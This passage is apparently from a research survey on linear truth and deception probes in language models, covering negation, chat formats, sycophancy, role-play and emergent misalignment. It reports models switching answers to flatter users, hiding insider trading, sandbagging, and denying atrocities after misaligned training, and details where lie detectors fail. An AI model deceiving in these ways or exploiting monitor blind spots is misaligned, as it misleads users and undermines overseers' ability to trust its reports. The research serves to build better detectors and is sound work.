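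Ying and colleagues note that poor transfer from one task to another also does not rule out a direction that works for both. One could look for such a direction by training a probe on both tasks together.

Probes score lower when the model hasn't learned the relevant facts, even on statements that take only one step. Vicidomini tested the Qwen model on 45 pairs of common facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols, and on 250 pairs from CounterFact, a dataset with many obscure facts. The model completed only 64 of 200 CounterFact prompts correctly. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.989 on the common facts and 0.854 on CounterFact.

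### Asking whether the statement is correct

In the experiments so far, the model read only a statement. Poulis and colleagues also put the question "Is the following correct?" before the statement and the word "Answer:" after it, and read the activation at the final colon. This changed the truth direction so much that, for F0 to F2, the directions learned with and without the question were almost at right angles. Probes trained on bare statements lost much of their accuracy at certain layers when the question was added to F0 and F1 statements, and the loss was consistently large on the counting tasks.

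The question about correctness also helped in some cases. At layer 25, a probe trained on bare single-operation equations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on F0 to F2, which rose to 1.0 when the prompt included the question. A probe trained on two-operation equations transferred weakly without the question and scored 0.96 with it. Transfer to the counting tasks, at the hard end of the ladder, remained poor with every prompt. The pattern differed in the Gemma models, where the improvement was mostly in transfer from counting to simple facts.

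A question adds several things to the prompt at once, and Poulis and colleagues ran controls to separate them:

- Replacing the final colon with a period made almost no difference.
- Keeping the question but leaving out "Answer:" gave directions very similar to those for bare statements.
- Replacing the question with "Green table running bright." or "Read the following sentence." and keeping "Answer:" still moved the directions, though by less, and did not bring the same improvement in transfer.

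It seems that the "Answer:" cue accounts for much of the change in direction, but that the better transfer also needs a question about correctness. A plausible reason is that the model is about to reply at "Answer:", so its activations there reflect the coming "yes" or "no". If so, the aliasing problem returns, because the reply nearly always matches the truth on easy facts.

### Better results in more capable models

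Bao and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion a year earlier. For eight models of increasing ability, they trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, such as animals, inventors and chemical symbols, and tested them on negated statements about the same topic.

| Models | Topics on which probes transferred to negation |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
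| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues argue from this trend that Levinstein and Herrmann were wrong to blame the probing method. They attribute the inconsistency to the weaker models and think a simple probe is enough once a model represents truth in the same way for both kinds of sentence. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer, so a probe at 0.55 would pass despite being almost useless.

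Probes trained on affirmative and negated single facts also transferred to compound statements. On Llama-3.1-8B they met the same standard for every topic with both "and" and "or", though they did noticeably better with "and" on animals, chemical symbols and translations. That fits the F2 result on the ladder, where joining two facts with "and" caused little trouble.

The same probes also worked on question answering. Bao and colleagues tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt generally improved the probes. On MMLU, giving wrong answers in three of the five examples made little difference, so the probes were responding to the final answer and not to the general reliability of the text. The probes had a higher AUROC on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU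 itself, perhaps because an 8-billion-parameter model can't answer many of the questions, which makes the labels poor training data.

In one experiment that comes close to a practical use, Llama-3.1-8B generated 20 answers to each trivia question, and 55.3% of them were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. This implies that it accepted about 93% of the correct answers but also about 65% of the wrong ones. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio et al., 2025) likewise built more realistic true and false statements from question-answering datasets, and found that the earlier findings only partly held up on two open models.

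### How much of the disagreement is real

Much of the apparent conflict over negation may come from the choice of layer. Bao and colleagues read Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the general and flipping directions about equally strong. When *g* and *f* are equally long, the formula gives an average gap of zero, so some topics should fall above chance and others below it. The result of four topics out of six roughly fits this. The same probes might well do better a few layers deeper.

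Layer choice does not explain the trend across models, though. Bao and colleagues probed the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B at the same layer, and both models have 32 layers, but the probes transferred on no topics in the older model and on four in the newer one. Either the older model never fully separates truth from negation, or it does so at a later layer. Probing Llama-2-7B at every layer would help settle this.

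Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on bare statements do badly when a question surrounds the statement, while Bao and colleagues found that such probes work on questions and answers. But Bao and colleagues read the activation at the end of a completed answer, which is similar to the end of a bare statement because the claim is complete in both, whereas in the experiment with "Answer:", the model had not yet replied.

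Difficulty accounts for another part. Most trivia questions require recalling a single fact, which puts them near the bottom of the ladder, and statements joined by "and" or "or" require combining only two. Poulis and colleagues suggest that the number of steps also explains why the probes of Bao and colleagues did worse on question answering than on logical variations of simple facts. Obscure facts, which are common in MMLU and TriviaQA, could produce the same drop.

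It is still unclear whether probes would work on counting statements in more capable models, as they seem to on negated ones. Poulis and colleagues tried the ladder only on models of up to about 9 billion parameters, and Bao and colleagues did not test counting. A model that counts reliably might represent the truth of F4 as cleanly as that of F0, or it might still use a separate direction for computed results.

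### False statements earlier in a conversation

All of these probes read the last token, and in nearly every test the claim ended at or just before that token. A lie in a real conversation may come several messages before the end. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, put each of 5,202 simple statements into short chats in which the assistant states it, then made longer versions by adding small talk after the statement. The models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B, and the test topics never appeared in the training data.

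Probes trained on bare statements worked quite well on short chats that ended with the true or false claim, but very poorly on longer chats. Probes trained on a short chat format also failed on the longer chats, so the switch from statements to dialogue was not the cause. The detector from Bürger and colleagues, which had fixed the failure on negated statements, showed a similar weakness.

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens suspected that the small talk drew the model's attention at the last token away from the false claim. They ended every conversation, in both training and testing, with a fixed instruction to consider whether the conversation contained a lie. Transfer from short to long chats improved greatly for every format, though it fell slightly between some of the short ones. A control instruction to count the letters in the conversation also improved transfer, but by less. So part of the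 benefit comes from ending every conversation the same way, and the rest from directing the model back to the question of truth.

The tests were easier than real monitoring in two ways. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens wrote the false claims into the chats themselves, so the models were processing falsehoods they had not generated. They also subtracted the average activation for each format and topic before applying the probe. This isolates the truth direction but requires similar conversations to average over, so someone checking a single chat would need another way to set the cutoff.

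## Whether one truth direction serves several kinds of truth

A statement can be true because of how the world is, by definition, or within a story. Ying and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on one kind of truth works on the others, and whether any of these probes can detect when a model gives a false answer to please its user. They concluded that a model has many truth directions. Some separate true from false in every domain they tested, some in a few domains, and some in only one. They call this the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis.

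### Five types of statement and two types of lie

Ying and colleagues began with five sets of true and false statements. Gemini-3-Pro, a Google model, wrote four of the sets, producing true statements and then a false version of each. Some false versions add "not", while others change a number or substitute wrong information, so no single word marks them all as false. The researchers then removed poor or ambiguous items by hand.

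| Type | True example | False example | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. | A triangle has four sides. | about 1,200 |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes. | about 1,200 |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 | about 1,200 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. | Peter Pan cannot fly. | about 1,200 |
| Ethical | "I told the jury the correct information." This is not wrong. | "I told the jury the correct information." This is wrong. | about 4,000 |

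In the first four sets, the user asks for a fact and the assistant replies with the statement. In the ethical set, adapted from the ETHICS dataset, the user describes an action and the assistant judges it.

The sycophantic set contains answers that a model changed to agree with a user. Ying and colleagues took multiple-choice questions on science, mathematics and medicine from MMLU and first asked each one on its own, treating the model's answer as its belief. They then asked it again with an invented biography of the user, for example as a Stanford physics professor who believes the answer is D. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the reply as a lie. The honest control has the same biography and question, but the user proposes the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe cannot find the lies by detecting agreement alone. Llama-3.3-70B,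 the main model in the study, switched only 8.5% of the time, but the set still has about 4,000 examples.

Some of these "lies" may be sincere. A physics professor's opinion is a good reason to reconsider an answer about physics, and a model that changes its answer for that reason has not lied. The model switched more often when it had been less confident, but both honest persuasion and flattery would produce that pattern. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, but a model can also be honestly persuaded to give up a correct answer. If the model sincerely changed its mind, a truth probe should not flag the new answer as a lie.

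The expectation-inverted set has about 600 examples. In each one, the user asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, and the reply is a true or false sentence from Azaria and Mitchell's data. Because the user expects a falsehood, Ying and colleagues label the false sentences honest and the true ones lies. On this set, a probe that detects literal truth should have an AUROC near 0, and one that detects whether the reply fits the request should have an AUROC near 1.

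They added three existing datasets in which a model deceives someone to achieve a goal. In one it plays a role, in another it hides insider trading, and in the third it deliberately does badly on a test (sandbagging).

### Where the probes transfer

The probes were logistic regressions on Llama-3.3-70B's layer 33 activations, averaged over the assistant's reply. Each had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from its own set. Probes trained on any of the five statement types also worked well on the other four and on some of the goal-directed deception, but they failed on the other two kinds of lying.

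| Training set | Test set | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | Empirical | 0.99 |
| Any of the five types | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lies | about 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lies | Definitional | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The five types | about 0.28 |
| All sets together | Each set | close to the best single-set probe |

Ying and colleagues chose the layer and type of probe partly by how well the probe transferred among the five types, which favors good transfer results among those types. This selection probably doesn't explain a difference as large as that between 0.99 and 0.55.

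The score of 0.28 is below chance because the expectation-inverted labels train the probe to score false sentences above true ones, and it tends to do the same on ordinary statements. With its sign flipped, the probe would score 0.72, which is mediocre for a truth probe.

The failure on sycophantic lies is harder to interpret because sycophancy, the reply format and the difficulty of the questions could each account for part of the drop. The assistant's reply is something like "I believe the best answer is (D)", so the claim is in the user's question. Many of the questions also require several steps of reasoning, and Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simple facts transfer poorly to such problems.

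### A better measure of similarity between probes

Two probes with similar directions should each work on the other's data. The usual measure of similarity, the cosine of the angle between the directions, counts every dimension of the activation space equally. Activations in Llama-3.3-70B have 8,192 dimensions, but Ying and colleagues estimate that those in their data vary appreciably along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can therefore differ greatly in the remaining dimensions without this affecting their scores.

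Ying and colleagues therefore weight the cosine by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data, which records how much the activations vary in each direction. For two probes *u* and *v*,

cos_Σ(*u*, *v*) = *u*ᵀΣ*v* / (√(*u*ᵀΣ*u*) · √(*v*ᵀΣ*v*)).

Suppose activations consist of two independent numbers, with variances of 100 and 1. The probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their ordinary cosine is 0. Their weighted cosine is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.98, because both probes' scores depend almost entirely on the first number. The probes (1, 10) and (−1, 10) have an ordinary cosine of about 0.98 but a weighted cosine of 0.

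The weighted cosine is also the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which is why it predicts transfer. A probe trained on the test domain nearly reproduces the labels, so any probe whose scores correlate strongly with that probe's will also rank the statements well. Across pairs of datasets, a linear fit on the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

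Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, later worked out why the relationship is so close to a straight line. Let *s* be the difference between a probe's average scores for true and false statements, divided by the scatter of the scores within each group. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the groups are equally large, and the reference probe separates them very well, then

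AUROC = Φ(*s*/√2) and cos_Σ ≈ *s*/√(4 + *s*²),

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. When *s* is 1, the AUROC is 0.76 and the cosine is 0.45. When *s* is 2, they are 0.92 and 0.71. Both curves flatten as *s* grows, and at similar rates, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line: AUROC is roughly 0.5 + 0.56 × cos_Σ, except near the ends.

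The relationship between weighted cosine and AUROC also held in two other models, at other layers, and for tasks such as guessing a writer's gender, with R² above 0.93 each time. R² fell to 0.79 when the reference probe was a difference of means. A bigger limitation is that the reference probe needs labeled examples from the target domain, and anyone who has those can measure the AUROC directly. The weighted cosine therefore helps explain a transfer result but can't be used to predict how a probe will do on an unfamiliar kind of lie.

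Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to detect correct answers in seven question-answering tasks and found that most pairs had an ordinary cosine below 0.5. This is weak evidence against a shared truth direction because, as the two-number example shows, two probes can have a low ordinary cosine and still detect the same thing. They also tested transfer directly, and those results don't depend on how similarity is measured. Probes for general-knowledge questions worked on one another's tasks, while those for biology and mathematics mostly did not transfer.

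### Erasing directions one at a time

To find directions of different generality, Ying and colleagues trained a probe, erased its direction from the activations, and trained again on what was left. If *v* is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the erasure is

*h*′ = *h* − (*v*·*h*)*v*.

After this step, no activation varies along *v*, so the next probe has to use a direction at right angles to it. Doing this first with all the domains pooled produced five directions that each worked fairly well in every domain. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading.

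They then erased these general directions, along with others shared by groups of domains, and trained probes on one domain at a time. These probes were still accurate on their own domain but mostly close to chance on the others. The same activations therefore contain both general and domain-specific information, and an ordinary probe trained on one domain can mix the two.

In a second experiment, Ying and colleagues looked for directions shared by some of the five types of truth but not all. They used a method called LEACE to remove everything a linear probe could use to identify truth in one type, then retrained probes on the others. The retrained probes still did perfectly on their own types and transferred well to some others, but they failed completely on some that they had handled before the erasure. The pattern of transfer depended on which type had been erased, as one would expect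 if different groups of types share different directions.

### Steering, and what chat training changes

Ying and colleagues tested whether a model uses these directions when it answers. They gave 1,024 factual questions to Llama-3.1-8B and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They then added a truth direction inside layer 15 and measured how the relative probability of the two answers changed.

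Steering along directions specific to one domain multiplied the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong one's by about 1.05 on average. Steering along the general direction multiplied it by about 0.93, because it raised the wrong answer's probability more than the correct one's. The effects were largest where the model already strongly favored the correct answer, so steering changed the model's confidence more than it corrected mistakes. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one.

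Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that the model uses only the specific ones. If so, the general direction would be useful for monitoring but not for steering. But the test covered only factual questions, which favors directions learned from facts.

The researchers also compared chat models with their base models, which have learned only to predict text and have not yet been post-trained into assistants. Probes trained on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the respective chat versions. The AUROC was also lower in the chat versions of a smaller Llama model and two Qwen models, though for Qwen only when they penalized large probe weights more heavily.

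Ying and colleagues propose that post-training moves sycophantic lying away from other kinds of falsehood in activation space, and that this may help explain why chat models flatter users more than base models do. The results fit the first claim, but the second is speculative because they did not test whether undoing the change would make a model less sycophantic. Even a score of 0.74 is too low for reliable detection, and they conclude that a detector of sycophantic lies must be trained on examples of them.

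### Failed transfer and shared directions

Ying and colleagues argue that a probe's failure to transfer does not rule out a shared truth direction, because the probe may not have identified it. Their argument is logically correct, and this is what happened when probes failed on negated sentences.

The positive evidence comes from the probe trained on all the sets together, but the inference from it is weaker, because such a probe can succeed by combining unrelated signals. Suppose that in one domain true statements sit at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0), while in another they sit at (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe trained on the first domain points along (1, 0) and gives every statement in the second a score of 0, so its AUROC there is 0.5. A probe trained on the second domain fails on the first in the same way. The direction (1, 1) still separates true from false statements perfectly in both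 domains, but only because it adds their two unrelated signals together.

In real models, a general truth direction may be roughly a sum of directions from separate domains. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven of their tasks did about as well as one made by adding the weights of seven separate probes. Ying and colleagues' five general directions don't rule this out, since a domain with several truth directions of its own can contribute a different one to each sum.

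A stricter test is to leave one task out of the joint training and see whether the probe works on it. When Azizian and colleagues did this, performance fell substantially on every task. Even the best weighted sum of the other six probes, found using labels from the missing task, did worse than a probe trained on that task.

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in a similar test. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets, depending on the model. Training on several datasets, excluding the one used for testing, raised the averages to between 0.73 and 0.91 for chat models but hardly improved them for three older GPT-2 models. The averages exclude a fourth dataset, HaluEval, which contains correct and made-up answers to questions. Probes trained on TruthfulQA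 scored 0.18 to 0.47 on it, although probes trained on HaluEval itself scored 0.99.

The choice of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. Cho and colleagues averaged results over three datasets, all made up of short questions or claims about science, common sense and general knowledge. Azizian and colleagues included mathematical word problems and specialist biology, and found good transfer only among general-knowledge tasks. Both results are consistent with truth directions that overlap more when the tasks are more similar.

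An appendix by Ying and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They fitted a model in which any group of domains could have its own shared directions, with a penalty on the total amount of shared and separate structure. The penalty counts a direction once however many domains use it, which favors a single direction common to all of them. The best fit still put most of the structure in directions shared by three to six domains. They conclude that some transfer fails because different groups of domains share different directions, not only because the training data lacked variety. This is in tension with their main text, where they attribute the failure to not having fully recovered a general direction.

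It is also doubtful that the jointly trained direction represents truth. Because of the expectation-inverted labels, a joint probe that succeeds on every set must score true sentences above false ones in ordinary conversation and below them after the instruction to act dishonestly. A probe for the prescribed answer behaves this way in the ally and rival game of *The Truth Was Never Gone*. But agreement with the expected answer cannot explain success on sycophantic lies, because the model also agrees with the user in the honest controls. The joint probe may detect a kind of honesty that depends on context, or may combine several signals that each work on some of the sets.

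### Finding a shared direction without examples of the lie

Even if a shared truth direction exists, it is of little use if recall data can't identify it. With 1,200 statements and 8,192 dimensions, a vast number of directions separate the true and false training statements perfectly. The training data can't be used to tell which of them would also detect a sycophantic lie, so aliasing is a problem here too. Ying and colleagues found their joint direction by training on examples of every kind of lie they tested, which is impossible for a kind nobody has seen. They recommend training on the most varied data available, but warn that new kinds of deception may still escape detection.

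Better labels can help to some extent. Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, had three small models answer trivia questions and then added the word "True" or "False" after each answer. They trained a probe, a small neural network, to detect whether the added word was right. Correct and incorrect answers received each word equally often, so the probe had to relate the word to the answer's correctness and could not succeed by using only cues such as correct answers tending to be shorter.

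These probes transferred better to new question sets than probes trained on ordinary correct-or-incorrect labels in five of six tests. On Gemma-2-2B, the AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.74 on HaluEval and from 0.54 to 0.65 on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects. The two kinds of probe read activations at different tokens, so the difference in labels may not account for all of the improvement. Every dataset here tests factual knowledge, so the results don't show whether the method would help with lies.

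In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried restricting which directions a probe can use. They trained deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B with 231 replies from role-playing scenarios, then tested them on sandbagging and two insider-trading tasks. In the first trading task, the model reports on its trades and may hide that it used inside information. In the second, the model has already hidden this, and someone then asks it directly whether it used inside information.

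They first found the top 100 principal components of the training activations. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. A greedy search then started with no components and repeatedly added whichever one most improved performance on the target task. They always fit the probe's weights on the role-playing data, but they chose the components using labeled examples from the target task.

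| Probe trained on role-playing | Trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All dimensions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |

The search used only 8 to 15 components on average, and on these two harder tasks it performed nearly as well as a probe trained on the target data. Choosing the components with the most variance, or those the original probe weighted most heavily, did not produce the same improvement on these tasks. Role-playing data can therefore supply suitable weights once someone knows which components to use. The direct question about trading is less informative because the ordinary probe already had an AUROC of 0.874 there.

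The greedy search used target labels, so it shows that a transferable subspace exists but cannot find one for an unknown lie. Yoo and Skapars therefore showed GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, the training examples at the two ends of each component and asked it to rate how likely the component was to help detect deception elsewhere. Keeping the 19 highest-rated components closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the greedy search on trading reports, but only 25% on sandbagging. This selection used no target data, so it is a fairer test of what would work on an unfamiliar lie.

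The descriptions of the selected components are less encouraging. One component contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details, and another detects hedging and defensive language. According to GPT-5-mini's output, honest people also deny things and hedge. A probe built from these components might transfer because liars in several settings talk alike, and it could then flag an honest model that correctly denies an accusation. Yoo and Skapars did not test what the components do by removing them while the model was running, and they studied only one model and one source of training data.

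Restricting a probe to a small subspace can also discard useful information. Bhandari and colleagues retrained their Gemma probe on progressively fewer of the highest-variance directions. With 64 of the original 2,304 dimensions, the probe kept 95% of its advantage over chance on HaluEval but only 56% on PopQA. With 16, its PopQA result was no longer clearly above chance. So low-variance directions can matter for obscure facts even when they seem unnecessary for more familiar material. This fits Yoo and Skapars' finding that variance is a poor guide to what transfers, but some useful directions may also lie outside their top 100.

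*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) suggests giving up on a single deception detector. A universal probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while matching probes to specific types of deception improved it by 0.108. The larger gain comes from choosing the best match after seeing the results, so using this approach in practice would require knowing in advance which type of deception to look for.

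## Misconceptions, past beliefs and implanted falsehoods

Many people believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. It doesn't, so this claim separates truth from common belief, which nearly always agree in the recall datasets. The model may have a belief of its own as well. Researchers usually count a claim as a model's belief if the model asserts it when nothing pushes it to do otherwise, stands by it when challenged and relies on it in later reasoning. A model might have learned the knuckle claim as a fact, or it might have learned that the claim is a myth. The score that a recall probe gives the claim should depend on what the probe tracks:

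| What the probe tracks | Score if the model has learned that the claim is a myth | Score if the model has learned the claim as a fact |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Low | Low |
| Common belief | High | High |
| The model's belief | Low | High |

If a model recognizes that a myth is false, a high probe score for the myth would suggest that the probe tracks common belief, while a low score would be consistent with tracking either the truth or the model's belief. Distinguishing these last two requires a falsehood that the model believes. Even then, we should not expect the probe to track the truth, because if the model has learned nothing that counts against the claim, its activations contain no information that would show the claim is false.

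People and models often disagree about misconceptions. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) compares four models with two groups of people from an earlier study. The two groups endorsed 63% and 51% of the myths, while the models endorsed between 8% and 24%. Llama-3.3-70B, the model used in most of the experiments below, endorsed 22%. The models endorsed more myths when the prompt expressed belief in them, so a single answer is weak evidence of what a model believes.

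### TruthfulQA and the missing test

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the best-known collection of misconceptions, contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a mistaken belief. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues count an answer as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false even though it is correct within astrology.

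TruthfulQA is a set of questions meant to elicit "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that a model gives because they are common in its training text. The researchers wrote questions, tried them on GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, and threw out those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more of the same kind without testing them.

The best version of GPT-3 answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a mid-sized GPT-3 answered that it would shatter into a million pieces, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The largest also answered that cracking your knuckles a lot may lead to arthritis. It might have learned these claims as facts, or it might have had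 better information and still imitated the usual answer. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to determine whether a model "knows" an answer that it doesn't give.

A recall probe could help with this question, but there seems to be no published test of one on TruthfulQA. Bao and colleagues and Bhandari and colleagues tested question answering with trivia, exam questions and obscure facts. When a model gets such questions wrong, it is usually because it hasn't learned the answer, not because a wrong answer is popular.

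Other researchers have trained probes on TruthfulQA itself. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports accuracies of at least 0.80 on TruthfulQA and its other natural-language benchmarks. The activations of current models therefore contain enough information to classify most of the answers correctly, but a direction learned from statements about cities might not capture it. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), a probe trained on TruthfulQA beat the model's own assessment of its answers by nearly 20 percentage points on new TruthfulQA questions, but was close to 50% accurate on some other datasets. This poor transfer is a reason to doubt that recall probes would do well on misconceptions, though transfer can fail in one direction and succeed in the other.

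### When a probe finds someone else's opinion

A probe can also pick up the opinion of a person mentioned in the text. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed this for probes trained without truth labels, including those of Burns and colleagues. Levinstein and Herrmann had already argued that properties other than truth can pass that method's consistency test, and Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no property of the question can pass it perfectly. Let *h* be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the others, and set the probabilities for "yes" and "no" to

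*p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*.

The first term of the training objective is then [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0, and the second is min{*h*, 1 − *h*}² = 0. The property could be anything, such as whether someone named Alice would answer yes.

They then tested what the probes learn in practice. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether movie reviews were positive or negative. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive. The activations still separated positive from negative reviews, but Alice's opinion stood out more.

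In a subtler version, on a topic-classification task, the prompt described Alice's general position but not her view of each item. The probes differed only in their random starting weights, and almost half of them learned Alice's answer instead of the correct one on the items where the two would differ. T5-FLAN-XXL, a chat-style model, showed a similarly clear effect only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

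Training on labels would have prevented this failure, because Alice's opinion of a review was random and so could not help predict the correct label. In recall data, though, anyone's likely opinion about a city agrees with the label, so a probe trained on the labels could again track opinion instead of truth.

### Flat-earthers and phlogiston

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing recall probes on misconceptions. Three models answered 1,486 questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once in character, for example as "a staunch flat-earther", an astrologer or a chemist who believes in phlogiston, a substance once thought to be released by burning. The probes had to score the assistant's accurate answer above the character's false one.

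Because the system prompt alone would reveal the answer, they also placed both answers after the character's prompt. In a further test, they made accuracy conflict with obedience. For instance, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares the correct answer in the wrong format, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the requested format, "[11]". The table shows the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

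| Training data | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | Accurate answer breaks a formatting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare statements about cities and translations | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as an assistant's replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Replies, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The low scores in the top row are probably due more to format than to misconceptions. Presenting the same facts as chat replies, and reading the activation at the marker that ends the reply, raised the AUROC from 0.628 to 0.899. The last column is more worrying, because both recall probes nearly always scored a wrong answer that followed instructions higher than a right answer that disobeyed them. Fixing this required training examples in which following instructions conflicts with answering correctly.

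Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether a probe follows the beliefs of the character that the model is playing. With chat-style training, it mostly doesn't. Their results do not show whether recall probes follow common belief, because most people today reject a flat earth and phlogiston, so common belief mostly agrees with the truth on these questions, unlike on cracked knuckles. They also kept only questions that the models answered correctly as assistants, so the truth agrees with the model's usual belief too. The averages include five characters from fictional worlds, whose false answers are not misconceptions.

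### What people used to believe

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), the false statements are ones that a historical person would have accepted. Charles Darwin, for example, would probably have agreed that "the luminiferous aether transmits light waves". Sturgeon and colleagues chose ten historical figures and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist, and had Claude Opus 4.6 write statements in these categories:

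| Category | True today? | Would the person have agreed? |
|---|---|---|
| Era-believed | No | Yes |
| Era-false | No | No |
| Era-true | Yes | Yes |
| Era-disbelieved | Yes | No |
| Modern-true | Yes | Could not have known |
| Modern-false | No | Could not have known |
| Simple facts true in every era | Yes | Yes |
| Obvious falsehoods | No | No |

The most informative comparison is between era-believed and era-false statements. Both kinds are false and cover the same topics, so they differ mainly in whether the person would have believed them. Each person has 120 statements of each kind.

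Sturgeon and colleagues trained an ordinary recall probe on 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's datasets. When Llama-3.3-70B was not role-playing anyone, the average raw score was +0.41 for era-true statements, −1.10 for era-believed ones and −0.97 for era-false ones. The probe therefore scored era-believed statements slightly below falsehoods that nobody believed, whereas a probe that tracked what people believed at the time would have scored them about as high as era-true ones. This is good evidence that a recall probe does not respond to past belief as such. It is weaker evidence about common belief today, because few people still believe in the aether.

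### Playing a character and changing a worldview

The main question for Sturgeon and colleagues was whether these scores change when a model takes on a character. To compare models, they rescaled the scores using the average for known true statements, *m*ₜ, and for known false ones, *m*_f:

calibrated score = (*s* − *m*_f) / (*m*ₜ − *m*_f).

A typical false statement therefore scores 0 and a typical true one scores 1. A shift of +0.28 means the scores of a group of false statements have moved 28% of the way from the typical false score to the typical true one.

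They compared three kinds of training. In role-play training, the model learned from 300 replies written in character. A deeper method, Open Character Training, also teaches the model to prefer replies that fit the character's worldview and to describe itself as that character. The third kind used bad medical advice to produce emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Besides using the probe, they measured how often the model stood by a false claim after the challenge "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and how often it reasoned from the claim when answering another question.

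| Training of Llama-3.3-70B | False statements scored | Shift in score | Stands by false claims | Reasons from them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Era-believed | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | Era-believed | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | Denial of atrocities and praise for those responsible | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The role-play model answered 98% of questions about its identity in character, but the probe's scores hardly moved. A probe that only tracked the model's answers would have shown a large shift. After emergent misalignment, the scores for some false claims rose much more. They rose by 0.16 for conspiracy theories, such as a staged moon landing, but by only 0.01 for false statements about ordinary facts.

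The +0.05 and +0.28 shifts come from different statements and different amounts of training, so they are not strictly comparable. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained a model to play the mathematician Ada Lovelace, using as many examples as the misaligned model had, the shifts were +0.17 and +0.44. The gap remains but is proportionally smaller, and the statements still differ.

Emergent misalignment also changed the truth direction. The cosine between the directions before and after training was 0.58, compared with about 0.97 for role-play. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore trained a new probe for each retrained model. When they used the original probe instead, the shift for denial of atrocities was larger (+0.48 rather than +0.29), so the new probes did not create the effect.

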